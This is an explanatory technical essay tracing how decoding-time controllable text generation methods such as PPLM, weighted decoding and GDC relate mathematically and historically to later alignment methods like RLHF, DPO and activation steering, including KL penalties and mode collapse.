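# What decoding-time controllable text generation anticipated about later alignment methods

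## Controllable text generation and the alignment methods that followed

Controllable text generation is a branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model's output have a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment or freedom from abuse, without making the text worse in other ways. Between about 2017 and 2022, much of this work used decoding-time control, which changes what a model writes during generation and leaves its weights (the numbers fixed in training) alone. Efforts to shape language models' behaviour have since largely been called alignment, the attempt to make a model act as its developers and users want. Alignment researchers train models on human preferences, use a score for answer quality to guide decoding, and modify models' internal activations. All of these methods closely resemble earlier work on controllable generation. Whether later researchers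 took their ideas from that work or arrived at similar equations independently differs from method to method.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 behind many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

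$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The decoding program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product over its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Most decoding-time control ultimately works by changing the logits. If only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last logit by 1 would change the probabilities to about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. This multiplies the odds of the third token by $e$, about 2.7, and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion to their original values.

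Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce dull, repetitive text, so decoders usually sample. They also often cut off the long tail of unlikely tokens, any one of which could derail a sentence. In top-k sampling, the decoder keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method known as PPLM, used k = 10. Dividing all the logits by a "temperature" below 1 also makes unlikely tokens less likely, but doesn't remove them.

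Every sampled token becomes input for the next step, so a small intervention early in a text changes the probabilities of all later tokens. This effect is still hard to calculate, and estimates of it from sampled text can be very noisy. For that reason, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left it out of the penalty they optimised in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* and proved a bound on the resulting error.

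The literature repeatedly uses two measures, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and perplexity. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over text drawn from the first distribution, of the log of the text's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for fluency, with lower perplexity taken to indicate more fluent text.

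### Attributes, and the case for leaving the weights alone

An attribute is a property that the user wants the text to have. In the early work it was usually a topic, a sentiment or the absence of toxicity. A language model gives $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. The goal of control is to generate from $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of the text given the attribute $a$. For example, Dathathri and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prefix "The potato". Without control, GPT-2 continued with text about seasonal vegetables and garlic mash. With control for negative sentiment, it produced a warning that potatoes make people fat and can kill them, and with control for science, it produced a paragraph on nutrition research.

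An attribute in this sense is a setting. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* that no absolute standard makes positive text better than neutral text, and the right choice depends on the use. A human preference between two answers, by contrast, is a judgment about which is better overall. Similar mathematics can serve both, but the difference affects how much the early experiments could have taught anyone about alignment.

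In 2019, the two main alternatives to decoding-time methods were to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each attribute or to train a conditional model from the start. Keskar and colleagues (2019) took the second approach with CTRL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and responds to more than 50 control codes. CTRL's results were good, but they had to choose the codes before training. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a lighter method. Their sentiment classifier had roughly a thousand trainable parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model it controlled, and their topic controls were word lists that required no training. Users could combine several attributes and set the strength of each, and setting every strength to zero restored the original model.

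The motive for decoding-time control has persisted since GPT-2. Entesari and colleagues justify their work by noting that retraining is a poor fit when the goal differs from user to user, changes over time or is available only through a black-box evaluator.

### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to control a model by changing its weights instead of its decoding. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2 in three steps.

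The first step was to collect comparisons, in which a paid labeller picked the best of four continuations the model had produced for the same passage. Asking for a choice worked better than asking for a score, because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores.

Next they trained a reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training raised the number for the continuation the labeller had picked, relative to the other three. The reward model could then score text no human had seen.

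The last step was reinforcement learning: the language model generated continuations, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring text more probable. The quantity to maximise was the reward minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ the continuation, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\rho$ the original. The penalty, averaged over the model's own output, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\rho$. Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for it. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also helped define their style tasks, since they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep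 the text coherent and on topic.

Those style tasks were positive sentiment and vivid description, both attributes in the older sense. Labellers preferred the model tuned on only 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. In 77% of cases, they also preferred it to a model tuned with the same algorithm against an automatic classifier of review sentiment, the sort of signal decoding-time researchers were using. This is decent evidence that the comparisons captured something the classifier missed, although the judges came from the same labelling service as the training data, a practice Ziegler and colleagues describe as perilous.

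Later versions of the recipe usually start with supervised fine-tuning and compare answers in pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with a simple classification loss. DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Representation engineering, named by Zou, Phan and colleagues in *Representation Engineering* (2023), means reading and changing a model's behaviour through directions in its hidden activations, the vectors that its layers compute on the way to the logits. The terminology varies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "activation engineering" as a synonym, whereas Zou and colleagues distinguish their programme by giving equal attention to reading. The survey *Representation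 Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats reading and control as separate steps. The control step alone is called activation steering.

### A chronology, 2016 to 2026

- November 2016: Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, tuned a recurrent neural network by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The paper appeared at a conference in 2017. Its sequences were melodies and text strings that encode molecules.
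- 2017 to 2019: Several groups developed weighted decoding, which adds weighted feature scores to the model's log-probabilities before the choice of the next token. In the account that Dathathri and colleagues give, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2017) used word lists and Holtzman and colleagues (2018) used discriminators, classifiers that estimate whether a text has the attribute. See and colleagues (2019) noted that the technique often sacrificed fluency and coherence.
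- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2.
- December 2019: PPLM appeared. It uses gradients from a small attribute model to shift the language model's hidden activations during decoding.
- April 2021: Yang and Klein published *FUDGE* (2021), in which a classifier looks at an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished one will have the attribute.
- March 2022: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, the product of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on GPT-3.
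- May to October 2023: DPO came first. In August Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered models by adding the difference between their activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". October brought representation engineering and also reward-guided decoding from Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

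By 2026 the separate lines of work had begun to merge. In June, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, inserted single tokens at points where a frozen model was highly uncertain, choosing them with gradients from a reward model. In July, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarised token-level methods with a rule that adds a weighted reward to the base model's log-probability, which is weighted decoding with a new score. The August survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) put controllable generation and alignment under one heading and divided the methods into training-stage and inference-stage, as Liang and colleagues had. In September, Entesari and colleagues combined three of the older ideas by searching for steering vectors that raise a reward, subject to a penalty that approximates the KL divergence. Their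 method reached the highest average reward in six of seven model-task combinations.

Meanwhile, researchers were documenting the failures of activation steering. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report that steering works far better for some concepts than for others, and that success correlates strongly with how cleanly the contrasting examples separate in activation space. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) followed in October with an evaluation suite.

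### What "anticipated" can mean

KL-regularised tuning is three years older than PPLM, and RLHF for language models is three months older, so decoding-time control did not simply come first and lead to alignment. Dathathri and colleagues used Ziegler and colleagues' RLHF-tuned GPT-2 as a baseline for PPLM. Human annotators found the intended positive sentiment in 84.4% of PPLM's samples and 13.3% of the baseline's. This gap does not show that RLHF is the weaker method, because the tuned model had learned to continue book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and the test used openings as short as "The potato". An outside sentiment classifier also rated 77.8% of the baseline's samples positive.

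The two lines also had different origins. Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had adapted it from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory. Dathathri and colleagues modelled PPLM on an image generator, the Plug & Play Generative Networks of Nguyen and colleagues (2017). But the two lines overlapped. One of the three training variants in Jaques and colleagues' 2016 paper is effectively decoding-time control, because it keeps the original model's probabilities and multiplies them at every step by the exponential of a learned score.

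A claim that early work anticipated later work needs some indication of what connects them. The strongest connection is documented influence, shown by citations, shared authors or reused equations. For example, Mudgal and colleagues named one version of their method CD-FUDGE, kept FUDGE's way of choosing tokens, and trained its scorer on a reward. They proved that, if the training texts come from the base model, this procedure fits the value function (the expected reward of the finished text, given a partial one) that KL-regularised reinforcement learning requires. Lin and Zhang likewise took a gradient formula from a 2025 method for controlled generation and replaced its sentiment discriminator with a reward model.

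A citation alone is weaker evidence of influence than a reused equation. Turner and colleagues call PPLM "an early antecedent" of activation engineering. But they get their vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another, without a classifier or gradients, and nothing in the citation indicates that the subtraction came from PPLM.

Sometimes there is positive evidence that two groups developed similar methods independently. Turner and colleagues state that Li and colleagues (2023) developed inference-time intervention independently of their own similar technique, activation addition. The differences between the methods are consistent with this. Li and colleagues used trained probes to choose which attention heads to alter and aimed only at truthfulness, while activation addition needs as few as two prompts and served a range of goals. Such evidence usually depends on a statement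 by one of the parties, as it does here.

Where neither sort of evidence exists, we can show only that the methods are similar. PPLM, like RLHF, uses a KL term to keep the altered model close to the original. Dathathri and colleagues cite no source for that term, although they cite Ziegler and colleagues elsewhere. The related-work discussion in Zou and colleagues' paper covers activation addition but not PPLM, so any influence from PPLM would be indirect. Later authors' accounts of the lineage do not settle such cases. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) lists PPLM among the early approaches to activation engineering, which is a reasonable way to group methods by what they do but does not show where the later ones came from.

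The resemblance between decoding-time control and RLHF can be mathematically exact even if neither group of researchers had read the other's papers. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed that the RLHF objective approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They describe weighted decoding and PPLM as attempts to simulate such a posterior during generation, without retraining.

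## The shared target: a base model reweighted by an attribute or a reward

Conditioning a language model on an attribute is an application of Bayes' rule. A discriminator supplies $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a text $x$ has the attribute $a$. Multiplying it by the base model's $p(x)$ gives, up to a scale factor, the probability of $x$ among texts that have the attribute:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

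The denominator $p(a)$ is the share of the base model's output that has the attribute. It is the same for every text, so it only rescales the products to sum to one. Because the two factors are separate, Dathathri and colleagues could pair GPT-2 with any small attribute model. They note that machine translation researchers had already used the same equation, which they called noisy channel modelling. In translation, one factor measures how natural a candidate translation is, and the other measures how well it accounts for the source sentence.

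### Control strength and a worked example

Users usually want to choose how strongly the attribute counts. The simplest way to allow this is to raise the discriminator's factor to a power $s$, the control strength:

$$p_s(x) = \frac{1}{Z_s}\,p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^{s}$$

Here $Z_s$ is the sum of the numerators over all texts. Strength 0 gives the base model, and strength 1 gives the exact conditional distribution. Strength 2 gives the distribution conditioned on two independent judges, each with the discriminator's probabilities, both finding the attribute in the text.

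Suppose a base model can continue a prompt in only three ways, A, B, or C. It assigns a higher probability to A, which rarely counts as positive, than to C, which nearly always does.

| Continuation | Base probability | Attribute probability | Target at strength 1 | Target at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

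At strength 1 the products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives the fourth column. The average attribute probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At strength 2 the average attribute probability is 0.69 and the divergence is about 0.90 nats. The second step therefore adds more divergence than the first and raises the average attribute probability less. C becomes more probable than B at a strength of about 1.87. As the strength grows without limit, the probability of C approaches 1, the average attribute probability approaches 0.9, and the divergence approaches 2.30 nats.

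### The same distribution from a reward and a penalty

Averaged over the texts that the model $\pi$ writes, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

To find the best possible $\pi$, define a candidate distribution:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Writing the KL divergence as an average log-ratio and merging the reward into it gives

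$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at $\pi = p_\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this optimum without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave the proof above in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

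If the reward is $\log p(a \mid x)$, then $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ equals $p(a \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, and the two targets are the same when $s = 1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty corresponds to stronger control. For the three continuations with $\beta = 1$, the strength-1 target does maximize the RLHF objective, with a score of $-1.20$. Leaving the base model alone scores $-1.60$, and always writing C scores $-2.41$.

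In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define the goal of alignment as sampling responses conditional on their being "good", with an adjustable exponent on the probability of goodness. They show that the reward to maximise must then be the log of that probability. DPO also depends on this reweighted optimum, since its loss comes from rearranging the optimum's formula to give the reward.

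Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the reweighted distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels on division by $Z$. Any reward with an upper limit can therefore be shifted until it is never positive. Its exponential then lies between 0 and 1, so it can formally serve as the probability of an attribute. But reweighting by it amounts to conditioning on a real event only if that number is the event's actual probability.

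### Collapse, and the Bayesian reading of RLHF

Korbak, Perez and Buckley first consider what happens without the penalty. If the only goal is a high average reward, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among the texts that tie for the highest score. They call this distribution collapse. In the example, the model would always write C, even though B also has the attribute half the time.

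They distinguish collapse from two better-known problems, poor exploration and a faulty reward. A learner that had tried every possible text would still end up with only the single best one, even if its reward measured human preference perfectly. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarisation, where it might seem that only the best output matters. It lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and a model's single most likely output is often poor. Methods that sample many answers and compare them tend to do better.

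With the penalty restored, the target is a Bayesian posterior with the exponentiated reward as its evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute. The technique picks a manageable family of distributions, here the language models that a given network can represent, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. For $\beta = 1$ and rewards that are never positive, the quantity it maximises is a lower bound:

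$$\log \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective. In the example, the left-hand side is the logarithm of 0.30, or $-1.20$, which is the score the strength-1 target reaches.

The other standard way to handle a posterior is to draw samples from it without building a model of it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley put decoding-time control in this category. Their simplest case is filtering, or rejection sampling, which means generating a text, discarding it if it is unacceptable and trying again. In the example, keeping each draw with a probability equal to its attribute probability would produce A, B and C in exactly the target proportions and keep 30% of draws. Korbak and colleagues describe weighted decoding and PPLM as more elaborate methods of the same kind.

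The analogy is looser for PPLM than for filtering. PPLM's sampling procedure is inspired by the Langevin sampler, which follows gradients with added noise and provably reaches the target distribution. But PPLM takes only 3 to 10 gradient steps per token, on the hidden activations, and then blends the resulting probabilities with the unmodified model's. This doesn't guarantee that the finished texts follow $p(x \mid a)$. Weighted decoding doesn't guarantee it either, because it approximates a target defined on whole texts by choosing one token at a time.

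For Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the main benefit of the Bayesian reading is that it separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. A system can fail because its target distribution is wrong or because it approximates the right one poorly. They also question whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for tuning language models. They argue that the divergence must account for RLHF's success, because reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while a method that minimises a divergence without being reinforcement learning works well. They acknowledge that the Bayesian reading does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, and that it gives little help in choosing $\beta$.

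### Generation with distributional control

The method that works without reinforcement learning, generation with distributional control (GDC), came from research on controllable text generation. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) let the user set conditions on the model's output as a whole, for example that every text is about sport, or that half of all texts mention a woman. A discriminator that scores one text at a time cannot express the second condition, because no single text can satisfy or violate it.

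Each condition fixes the average value of a feature $\phi_i(x)$, such as 1 for a text that mentions a woman and 0 otherwise. Many distributions would satisfy the conditions, and GDC aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. A classical result from information geometry gives its form, either exactly or as closely as desired:

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)}$$

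This is the reweighted base model again, with $\lambda_i$ in place of $1/\beta$. In RLHF the developer chooses $\beta$ and finds out afterwards how common the rewarded property has become, whereas in GDC the user chooses how common it should be and the algorithm solves for $\lambda_i$. If every text must satisfy a yes-or-no condition, the target has no exponential factor and is just the base model with all failing texts removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

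GDC first samples texts from the base model, weights each by $e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)}$ and adjusts the $\lambda_i$ until the weighted averages of the features $\phi_i$ match the user's conditions. Then it trains a copy of the model to imitate the target. It cannot sample from the target directly, so it draws texts from a stand-in model and gives more weight to those that the stand-in produces too rarely compared with the target. Whenever the copy gets closer to the target than the stand-in is, it becomes the new stand-in. GDC therefore changes the model's parameters, as RLHF does, although its tasks came from the decoding-time literature.

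Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments on GPT-2 with yes-or-no conditions. Nine used single words, four used word lists from PPLM, and four used classes from PPLM's classifiers. The word "amusing" appears in about 6 of every 100,000 GPT-2 samples, so filtering would need nearly 17,000 samples for each text kept. They compared GDC with plain reward maximisation and with the KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues. Plain reward maximisation satisfied the conditions quickly but moved very far from GPT-2 and produced repetitive text. The KL-penalised method reached slightly higher reward than GDC, but its output was less varied and its training much less stable.

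The samples for the class "very positive" show how much variety could be lost. Of 10,000 texts from the KL-penalised model, 4,418 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting local journalism, and 3,560 were copies of a second sentence. A variant trained to maximise the target's own probability wrote the journalism sentence all 10,000 times. The GDC texts that Khalifa and colleagues list each occurred once. However, some of GDC's output still failed the conditions when training stopped.

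GDC also missed its target proportions. A GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and GDC raised this to roughly 36%, against a goal of 50%. When Khalifa and colleagues set goals of 40% scientists and 40% artists, GDC raised scientists from 1.5% to about 20% and artists from about 10% to about 32%.

The formula shows that the two approaches are close even in this case. Raising the share of female biographies from 7.4% to 50% multiplies their odds by 12.5, so $\lambda$ is about 2.5. A KL-penalised reward of 1 for each female biography would have the same target if $\beta$ were 0.40, but RLHF itself gives a developer no basis for choosing that value.

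GDC is also a documented case of controllable generation influencing alignment theory. Tomasz Korbak interned with Elsahar and Dymetman, and says in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) that half of its material came from that period. The thesis presents RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, the family of methods to which GDC belongs. GDC also borrowed from reinforcement learning. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that its training suffered from the same noisy gradients, and they made it more stable with a standard remedy from reinforcement learning, subtracting a typical value from each sample's score.

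### Forward and reverse KL

RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and its target $p^*$, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$, which averages over texts that the model writes. GDC minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over texts from the target.

The difference matters when the model cannot match its target exactly. For the strength-1 target of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a model that never writes A but keeps B and C in the right ratio has a reverse divergence of only 0.22 nats, because the average is over the model's own texts, which never include A. Its forward divergence is infinite, because the target includes A and the model gives it no probability. Minimising reverse KL can therefore produce a model that omits some kinds of text, which researchers call mode-seeking behaviour. Minimising forward KL pushes the model to cover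 everything in the target, but sometimes the model then also produces text that the target would exclude.

Forward KL is harder to use. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable and notes that the usual reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models all minimise reverse KL. GDC avoids sampling from the target by reweighting samples from another model, but the weights can vary enormously, which makes its gradients noisy.

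### Where variety is lost

Under the Bayesian reading, a model can lose variety either because its target lacks variety or because training fails to reach the target. In the GDC experiments the rewards were 0 or 1, so the KL-penalised method's target kept GPT-2's relative probabilities for all satisfactory texts. Two sentences about journalism don't make up most of GPT-2's positive writing, so the method's collapse onto them must have come from training that failed to reach the target.

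In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), again including Dymetman, also attribute reasoning models' loss of variety to reverse KL. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. They replace reverse KL with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, controlled by a number $\alpha$.

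The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. With one attempt per problem, the model trained with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, solved far more problems than the untuned model, but with 16 attempts the untuned model solved more. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, close to forward KL, the new method solved the most problems in 256 attempts, and with $\alpha$ near 1 it matched the reinforcement learning methods on single attempts.

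However, these runs had no KL penalty by default, and some other researchers also omit it. With $\beta$ at zero, the target is no longer a reweighted base model, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley had shown that this objective permits collapse. GRPO with a strong penalty kept much more variety but still solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the setting with $\alpha$ at 0.25, so the choice of divergence seems to matter too, at least for this model and task.

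GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target. They argue that the contrast between mode-seeking and covering behaviour holds for simple families of distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough model could match the target under either divergence, and the question becomes whether the target itself is varied. The ratio between two texts in the target is

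$$\frac{p_\beta(x_1)}{p_\beta(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\,e^{(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}$$

They describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, if the base model assigns two texts equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the text with the higher reward is more than $10^{43}$ times as probable in the target. In the three-continuation example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 is enough to give C 99% of the probability.

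The penalty prevents collapse only when $\beta$ is large enough compared with the differences in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a model trained with the penalty cannot collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every option that the base model allows. It does, but a text with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

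Reversing the KL penalty does not remove the danger. Penalising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ changes the target, unlike using forward KL to approach the original one. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that, under the reversed penalty, a strategy with 10% of the base model's probability rises to at least 99% once its reward lead reaches 90 times $\beta$. Under the usual penalty, a lead of about 7 times $\beta$ is enough. The reversed penalty therefore allows a much larger lead, but a lead of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$ exceeds both thresholds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which any KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model already gives that outcome.

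Part of the disagreement is about what counts as variety. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the target keeps them in the base model's proportions. Kruszewski and colleagues consider this ideal because it preserves everything the base model learned. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a failure because unusual correct answers remain as rare relative to the others as they were in the base model. Their method raises the rewards of less likely good answers until all good answers are equally probable in the target, which deliberately cancels the base model's part of the formula among those answers.

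The dispute limits how much the shared formula can unify the field. For yes-or-no rewards, the target keeps the base model's mix of acceptable texts, so any further loss of variety comes from the approximation. For graded rewards and a small $\beta$, the target itself has lost most of the base model's variety, so a decoding-time method that sampled from it exactly would be as repetitive as a model tuned to match it exactly.

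### When a reward is not a log-probability

The two targets coincide only if the reward is the logarithm of a probability, and in practice it usually isn't. If a developer used the discriminator's probability as the reward for the three continuations, with $\beta = 1$, the target would be about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, which is much weaker control than conditioning. Using the discriminator's raw score, the log-odds of the attribute, would give 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71. The log-probability, the probability and the log-odds all rank the continuations in the same order, but using them as rewards leads to very different models.

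Reward models trained on human comparisons resemble the last case. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all of those rewards would fit the comparisons equally well, so a single reward cannot be interpreted as a log-probability. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference response for each prompt and call another response good if people would prefer it to the reference. They then use the log-probability that a response is good as its reward.

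The change matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model probably cannot tell two such responses apart reliably, so the large shift under the raw reward may be based on noise.

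Wang and colleagues tested the transformation by tuning a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful, harmless or both. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the rewards for the model's own responses. When they combined the two goals, the transformed rewards gave better results than the raw ones at every level of KL divergence. Other language models judged the results, including one trained on the same preference data, so this is moderate evidence that human readers would agree. The result suggests that treating alignment as conditioning can help improve a system as well as describe it.

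Calibration is also a problem in the older work, since a classifier's probability may be wrong and an exponent above 1 magnifies the error. Errors in a learned reward can be worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) conclude in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against over-optimisation when the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme errors are relatively common).

### The other ancestry: control as inference

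RLHF did not get its target from controllable text generation. Researchers in optimal control had studied the same mathematics for years. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces inference over exponentiated rewards to Emanuel Todorov's 2009 work. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives several versions of the idea in a common framework, including KL-divergence control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

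The derivation adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step of a task, which records whether the step was "optimal". Its probability is defined as the exponential of the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$$

Conditioning on every step being optimal then reweights the probability of each sequence of actions in proportion to the exponential of its total reward. The optimality variable plays the same role as the attribute in controllable generation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley based their derivation on this framework. In their example, which fits both traditions, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the optimality variable means that the text is inoffensive.

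The equivalence is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When chance plays a part, conditioning on success in the basic version also conditions on good luck, so an agent that planned this way might take a terrible risk because one possible outcome is very good. Levine corrects this by constraining the inference so that the agent cannot assume good luck. Text generation mostly avoids the problem because, as Jaques and colleagues point out, the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. Conversations reintroduce chance, since the model does not choose the user's replies.

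This tradition supplied RLHF's KL penalty, whereas PPLM's formula came from image generation. Both lead to the same distribution because each makes the smallest change to a base model that accounts for some further evidence.

Levine's framework also shows that, to sample from the target exactly, at each step a decoder needs the probability that everything still to come will be optimal, given a candidate action. For text with a desired attribute, this is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text so far and a candidate next token.

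## Scoring the next token: from word lists to value functions

The probability that a finished text will have an attribute is hard to calculate from a partial text, because the number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length. The first weighted-decoding systems avoided this calculation by scoring each candidate word on properties that a program could look up immediately.

### Word lists and star ratings

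*Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that writes short poems. The user supplies a topic, and the program finds related words that rhyme. It then works out every sequence of words that fits the metre and has those rhymes at the ends of its lines. A recurrent neural network chooses among these sequences, and it can't break the metre because the program only lets it pick words that fit.

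Style is a matter of degree, so Ghazvininejad and colleagues controlled it with weights instead. Each candidate word $w$ adds this amount to the score of the poem so far:

$$\log p(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature of the word and $\lambda_i$ is its control strength. There are eight kinds of feature. The cursing feature is 1 if the word is on a list of curse words and 0 otherwise. The alliteration feature is 1 if the word starts with the same consonant sound as the previous word. Sentiment and concreteness come from dictionaries that give each word a number, and the other features cover repetition, word length, topical words, and words the user requests or bans. A requested word gets a bonus of 5. Since the scores are logarithms, this multiplies the word's weight by $e^5$, or about 148.

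Users could change most of the strengths with sliders. In one example, asking for more positive sentiment and more alliteration changed "A lonely part of you and me tonight" to "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

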